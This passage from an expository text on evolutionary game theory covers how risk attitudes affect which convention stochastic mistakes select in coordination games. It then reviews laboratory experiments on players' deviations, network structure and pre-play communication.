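q(β) = (e^(4β) − e^(2β)) / ((e^(3β) − 1) + (e^(4β) − e^(2β))).

It reaches one half when y⁴ − y² = y³ − 1, where y = e^β. Collecting the terms and dividing by y − 1 gives y³ = y + 1. The only real solution is y ≈ 1.325, so β ≈ 0.28. In a large population, mistakes select all-A if β is below 0.28 and all-B if it is above.

| Risk parameter β | Critical mass of A | Mistakes from all-B to all-A (100 people) | Mistakes from all-A to all-B (100 people) |
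|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 11% | 11 | 90 |
| −0.5 | 23% | 24 | 77 |
| 0 | 40% | 40 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 57% | 58 | 43 |
| 1 | 71% | 72 | 29 |

A person at the cutoff clearly likes risk, since she values a coin toss between 0 and 4 at about 2.54 and so prefers it to a certain 2.5. A population that dislikes risk is even harder to move away from all-A than a risk-neutral one. The cutoff also depends on how people make mistakes. It rises to about 0.42 under the logit rule, where mistakes that lose more payoff are rarer.

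Mohammadi and colleagues prove the same pattern for every symmetric two-strategy coordination game in which one strategy has the higher equilibrium payoff and the other has the higher worst-case payoff. People who like risk enough reach the equilibrium with the higher payoff, and people who dislike it enough reach the other. If one strategy is better in both respects, people who make mistakes reach its equilibrium whatever their attitude to risk.

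Under uniform matching, liking risk reduces the number of mistakes needed to leave all-A, which shortens the wait. But that number still grows with the population, so a large population can remain at all-A for an extremely long time. On Ellison's circle, the number of mistakes needed does not grow with the population. If everyone has one neighbour on each side and a β above 0.28, each person prefers B as soon as one neighbour plays it, so B spreads from a single mistake.

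### When attitudes to risk differ

Real populations contain both cautious and risk-seeking people. In *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games*, Mohammadi, Fong and Zhang (2026) consider two groups with different values of β whose members meet one another at random. They find that mistakes can select a state in which the risk-seekers play B and the cautious play A.

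Let s be the share of B-players above which the risk-seekers prefer B, t the corresponding share for the cautious group, and p the risk-seekers' share of the population. In a large population, mistakes select the divided state alone if

2s < p < 2t − 1.

Suppose the risk-seekers in the running game have β = 2 and the cautious people have β = −0.5. Then s is 0.12 and t is 0.77, so the population stays divided if between 24 and 54 percent are risk-seekers. With 40 risk-seekers and 60 cautious people, it takes 13 mistakes to move from all-A to the divided state and 28 to move back. It takes 24 mistakes to move from all-B to the divided state and 37 to move back.

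The division lowers the average payoff, which in the running game is 5p² − 4p + 3 when a share p plays B. With 40 percent risk-seekers it is 2.2, compared with 3 at all-A and 4 at all-B. Given their own attitudes to risk, people in both groups would prefer all-B, because they would then earn 4 for certain. Nobody can bring that about alone, and each person's current strategy is her best response to a mixed population.

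The welfare loss varies with the payoffs. In Mohammadi and colleagues' example, with 30 percent risk-seekers, the average payoff is 1.97 in the divided state, 2 at the safer equilibrium and 4 at the efficient one. In the running game, the divided state is worse than all-A when fewer than 80 percent play B.

A planner could also reach the efficient equilibrium by changing some people's attitudes to risk, which is easiest to imagine when the people are autonomous agents that the planner has trained. If everyone in the running game starts out risk-neutral, the planner only needs to raise β to 0.6 for slightly more than 20 percent of a large population. If the planner added new risk-seekers instead, it would need over 25 for every 100 existing members.

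Changing too few people can lower the average payoff, no matter how risk-seeking they become. If the planner raises β to 3 for 15 percent of the population, those people play B while the rest keep playing A, and the average payoff falls from 3 to about 2.5.

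## What people do in laboratory coordination games

Whether mistakes lead a population to all-A or all-B depends partly on who makes them and when. Experimenters can observe this by having people play a coordination game for many rounds and recording every choice that is not a best response. They usually call these choices deviations rather than mistakes, because some are deliberate.

### How often people choose best responses

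In *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, Lim and Neary (2016) recruited 240 students in Hong Kong for twelve sessions, each with 20 people and 200 rounds. In every round, each person chose a or b and played that action against everyone else. Some people preferred to coordinate on a and the others on b. In the first of three versions, eleven people earned 0.57 when everyone played a and 0.43 when everyone played b, while the other nine earned 0.33 and 0.67. Before each round, people saw how many had chosen each action in the previous one.

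In Lim and Neary's experiment, more than 92 percent of choices were best responses to the previous round. Mäs and Nax (2016), in *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, found 96 percent when people played a similar game on networks. So best-response dynamics describes most choices well, though Lim and Neary's design encouraged such behaviour. Their subjects usually had ten seconds to decide and saw nothing about rounds before the previous one, which made more elaborate strategies difficult.

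Deviations from best response did not look like random mistakes. In the first version, when a was their best response, people who preferred a deviated 2 percent of the time, while those who preferred b deviated 21 percent of the time. People who had just deviated did so again in the next round about half the time, while those who had just chosen a best response deviated 3 or 4 percent of the time. Deviations also became rarer as a session went on. In exit surveys, some people said they deviated to show the others they were unhappy with the current state.

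Models with uniform mistakes assume that everyone errs equally often, in every state and independently of what they did before. Lim and Neary's subjects violated all three assumptions, which can speed up change. If several people dislike a convention and each keeps deviating for a few rounds, their deviations overlap much more often than independent mistakes would. Play moved between basins of attraction at least five times in every session, and 27 times in one. These moves were frequent partly because the game also has an equilibrium in which each group plays its favourite action, and in the first version of the game two deviations are enough to upset it.

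Lim and Neary chose the payoffs of their third version so that the predicted long-run convention depends on the type of mistake people make. If mistakes are uniform, the prediction is a, which 15 of the 20 people preferred. It is b if costly mistakes are rarer, as under the logit rule, or if people deviate only towards their favourite action. The populations eventually converged to a, as the uniform model predicts, although people's deviations were not uniform. This is weak evidence for the uniform model because there were only four sessions of this version, and especially because a large majority preferred a from the start.

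### What the deviations depend on

Theorists disagree about whether people err less when they are satisfied or when a mistake would lower their payoff more. The experiments give some support to each view.

Mäs and Nax found that people deviated less when deviating would lose them more, which would help all-A persist. Lim and Neary found that people deviated less when the best response had a high payoff, regardless of the alternative's payoff, which would help all-B persist. But this effect was clear in only one of Lim and Neary's three games. Lim and Neary suggest that their data are better suited to the question, because payoffs could take only six values in half of Mäs and Nax's treatments, compared with 80 in each of theirs. Mäs and Nax's subjects also did not know the network or the other players' payoffs. The two studies also disagree about whether deviations cluster in time, which Mäs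 and Nax saw little sign of.

Hwang, Lim and colleagues (2018), in *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice*, used a game with five possible contracts. Two populations of ten people met in random pairs for 200 rounds, and both members of a pair earned nothing unless they chose the same contract. Contracts that were better for one side were worse for the other, and people knew only their own side's payoffs. Again more than 90 percent of choices were best responses. People deviated about 11 percent of the time when the best response was a contract that paid their side poorly, and 2 or 3 percent of the time when it paid their side well. This does not settle the disagreement, because someone who deviates alone in this game earns nothing, and so loses the whole payoff of the best response. The two explanations therefore make the same prediction.

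The experiment is more informative about the direction of deviations. With five contracts, someone who deviates can ask for more or less than her best response would give her. Of the 1,012 deviations, 844 are consistent with people trying to get a better contract. Hwang and colleagues call such deviations intentional. They prove that in large populations the long-run contract depends both on whether deviations are intentional and on whether people deviate less often when they would lose more by it. If both are true, as their data suggest, deviations lead in the long run to the contract that gives the two sides equal payoffs. Only one of the five sessions ended at that contract, but Hwang and colleagues point out that the long-run outcome can't be inferred from the convention a group reaches within 200 rounds.

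In the running game, everyone prefers all-B. If people there also deviated mainly towards the outcome they wanted, they would occasionally try B when everyone was playing A, but would have little reason to try A when everyone was playing B. These deviations could then select the efficient equilibrium. This is a conjecture, because both experiments in which people deviated this way involved groups with opposed preferences.

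Other departures from the uniform model matter less for selection. Mäs and Nax found that some people deviate more than others, and Newton proves that all-A can remain stochastically stable when people follow different rules or switch between rules. Each rule must satisfy a condition that roughly means a person is at least as likely to switch from B to A as from A to B when everyone else's choices are reversed. In the running game, best responses satisfy this condition with either uniform mistakes or mistakes that are rarer when they lose more payoff, but a rule under which people deliberately try B and never A violates it.

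Some deviations may come from imprecise thinking about the payoffs. In *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, Frydman and Nunnari (2025) drew the payoffs of coordination games from either a narrow or a wide range. People coordinated more often when the range was narrow, and Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to cognitive noise. The error rate in a given game may depend on which other games people have recently faced, so a rate measured in the laboratory may not apply in other settings.

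### Groups, circles and lattices

Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, tested whether it matters who meets whom. In their game, the safe strategy A earns 80 against A and 60 against B, while the efficient strategy B earns 10 against A and 90 against B. The critical mass is 30 percent, so A is favoured a little more strongly than in the running game.

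Some people played in closed groups of three, in which each person played with both others. Others had two or four neighbours on a circle, or four neighbours on a lattice. They knew how many neighbours they had and that their neighbours also had other neighbours, but they did not know the layout. After each of the 20 rounds, they saw how many of their neighbours had chosen each strategy. In some treatments people earned the average payoff from their partners, as in most of the theory, and in others they earned only the lowest. Each row of the table covers eight separate populations.

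| Who meets whom | Payoff | Share of A, round 1 | Share of A, all rounds | Populations that ever reached all-A | Populations that ever reached all-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| group of 3 | lowest | 29% | 15% | 2 | 7 |
| circle of 8, two neighbours | lowest | 47% | 75% | 8 | 1 |
| group of 3 | average | 25% | 12% | 1 | 8 |
| circle of 8, two neighbours | average | 31% | 28% | 2 | 5 |
| circle of 16, four neighbours | average | 47% | 34% | 1 | 4 |
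| lattice of 16, four neighbours | average | 51% | 61% | 5 | 1 |

The first two rows come from an earlier paper, *Coordination and local interaction* (1998), which concluded that fixed groups quickly coordinate on the efficient equilibrium while circles eventually reach the risk-dominant one. All eight circles reached all-A at some point. Berninghaus and colleagues say in their introduction that all eight ended there, but their detailed results show that only four did.

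This apparently strong support for Ellison's prediction that A spreads around a circle depends on the payoff rule. If a person has one neighbour playing A and one playing B, and earns only the lower of the two payoffs, A gives her 60 and B gives her 10. With average payoffs, A gives her 70 and B gives her 50, so A is still better, but by much less. On the circle with average payoffs, people chose A only 28 percent of the time, and the difference from the closed groups was not statistically significant. In four of the eight circles, everyone was playing B early on and continued to do so until the last round, so there were no A players from whom A could spread.

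Behaviour at the border between A-players and B-players helps to explain the difference. The next table shows how people with one neighbour of each kind responded, depending on their own choice in the previous round.

| Payoff on the circle of 8 | B-players who switched to A | A-players who switched to B |
|---|---|---|
| lowest | 34.5% | 13.3% |
| average | 19.6% | 17.9% |

If everyone chose best responses, all these B-players would switch and none of the A-players would. With the lowest payoff, the border still tends to move in A's favour. With average payoffs, it moves about equally often in each direction, so contagion almost disappears. People stuck to their previous choice much more than a best-response model allows, perhaps out of inertia or because some liked one strategy more than others did. But they became more responsive over time. With average payoffs, the share of people who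 chose A when they had one neighbour of each kind rose from 40 percent in the first ten rounds to 60 percent in the last ten.

The closed groups are also a poor model of uniform matching in a large population. Each member of a group of three is one of only two partners for each of the others, so she can hope to lead them to B by example. When one partner had played A and the other B, members of closed groups chose B about 70 percent of the time, although A was the best response. Berninghaus and colleagues suggest that people may have accepted a loss now in the hope of reaching the better equilibrium. They also cite similar evidence from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, who found in 1990 that small groups reached the best equilibrium in a related game, while large groups reached the safest and worst one.

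People chose A far more often on the lattice than on the circle with four neighbours, 61 percent of the time compared with 34 percent, even though both groups had the same instructions. This was surprising because, with four neighbours and a critical mass of 30 percent, A can spread around a circle by best responses alone but stops at a straight border on a lattice. No lattice settled into an equilibrium in which the two conventions coexist.

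Berninghaus and colleagues attribute the difference to how often neighbours changed strategy. People on the lattice changed strategy in 14.1 percent of decisions, compared with 10.9 percent on the circle, and those whose neighbours had changed more often were more likely to choose the safe strategy. In simulations where everyone followed the same simple rule, choices also changed more often on the lattice, so the layout may cause the instability. The simulations did not reproduce the higher share of A, because the simulated players did not react to how often their neighbours changed strategy.

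### Conflicting results on networks

Other experiments found a weaker tendency towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. In *Global versus local interaction in coordination games*, Boun My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer had people play a two-person coordination game for 50 rounds. In each round they met either anyone in their population or one of their two neighbours. The results differed sharply from those of the 1998 circle experiment.

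Boun My, Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Structure d'interactions et problème de coordination*, compare twelve groups in which people could meet anyone in their group with twelve in which they met only their two neighbours. Depending on the payoffs, the critical mass of the safe strategy, meaning the share of others who must play it for it to be the best response, was 46, 33 or 20 percent. In both settings, the efficient strategy was the most common first choice. When people could meet anyone, the first choices largely determined the last ones, as best-response dynamics predicts. With neighbours, groups converged to the risk-dominant equilibrium more often as the safe strategy became more attractive. This departs from the theory, because the safe strategy is the best response to even one neighbour playing it at all three values, so strict best responders would behave the same way in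 each case.

Groups in which people played with their neighbours did not converge faster. This does not contradict Ellison's result, which is about how long a population takes to leave the wrong convention through mistakes.

Cassar (2007), in *Coordination and cooperation in local, random and small world networks*, found that people tended towards the efficient equilibrium on all three networks. They chose the efficient strategy most often on small-world networks, where most links are local but a few connect distant people. *Equilibrium Selection in Network Coordination Games* reports that experienced players coordinated on the efficient equilibrium even though it was not risk-dominant. Inexperienced groups reached an equilibrium by gradual adjustment, and the shape of the network did not affect their chance of reaching the efficient one. People's reactions to deviations also cast doubt on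 the claim that noise favours the risk-dominant equilibrium.

Together, these experiments do not show that playing with neighbours generally leads people to the safe equilibrium. It did so most clearly when a single neighbour playing A greatly reduced the payoff from B. Many people begin with B, and a group that quickly reaches all-B may stay there for the rest of a short session. In Berninghaus and colleagues' experiments, populations that reached all-B did so sooner than others reached all-A.

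### Messages and costly signals

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) let either one or both players in a pair, depending on the treatment, send a non-binding message before they played. They used two kinds of coordination game, those with a cooperative strategy and those in which one strategy was less risky than the other, as in the running game. Messages from one player made the efficient equilibrium more common in the games with a cooperative strategy. Berninghaus and colleagues cite the same experiments as evidence that announcements by all players can help, but stress that the effect depends greatly on the kind of communication.

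Laboratory subjects already share a language, unlike the people in Matsui's theorem. If messages help subjects at once, that supports the idea that people believe meaningful announcements, but it does not show that drift in how people would reply to unused messages would lead a population to the same outcome.

People can also signal by giving something up. Berninghaus and colleagues describe an experiment in which a player could decline to play and take a payment larger than the risk-dominant equilibrium would give her. This option made the efficient equilibrium easier to reach, as forward induction predicts. An auction for the right to play had a similar effect. Lim and Neary's subjects could not talk, and some used deviations as signals instead. Talking may help partly because a message, unlike a deviation, does not reduce the sender's payoff.

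### Short sessions and long-run theorems

A session of 20 or even 200 rounds is far too short to test which equilibrium rare mistakes select under uniform matching. Suppose 21 people play the running game and each errs independently 7.6 percent of the time, the average rate in Lim and Neary's sessions. The eight simultaneous mistakes needed to leave all-B would occur about once in 11,000 rounds, or about 30 hours of uninterrupted play at ten seconds a round. With an error rate of 1 percent, the expected wait would be thousands of years.

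The test is more feasible on a circle, where each of the same 21 people would have one neighbour on either side. Two adjacent people would err together about once in nine rounds, and one such pair of errors is enough to start the spread of A if everyone else chooses best responses. Experimenters can therefore test whether A spreads, provided that people make enough mistakes during the session.

Berninghaus and Ehrhart found in 1998 that groups who expected to play more rounds together were more likely to coordinate on the efficient equilibrium. This may be because people with more rounds ahead have more to gain from accepting early losses to establish B. Best-response dynamics rules out this kind of foresight.
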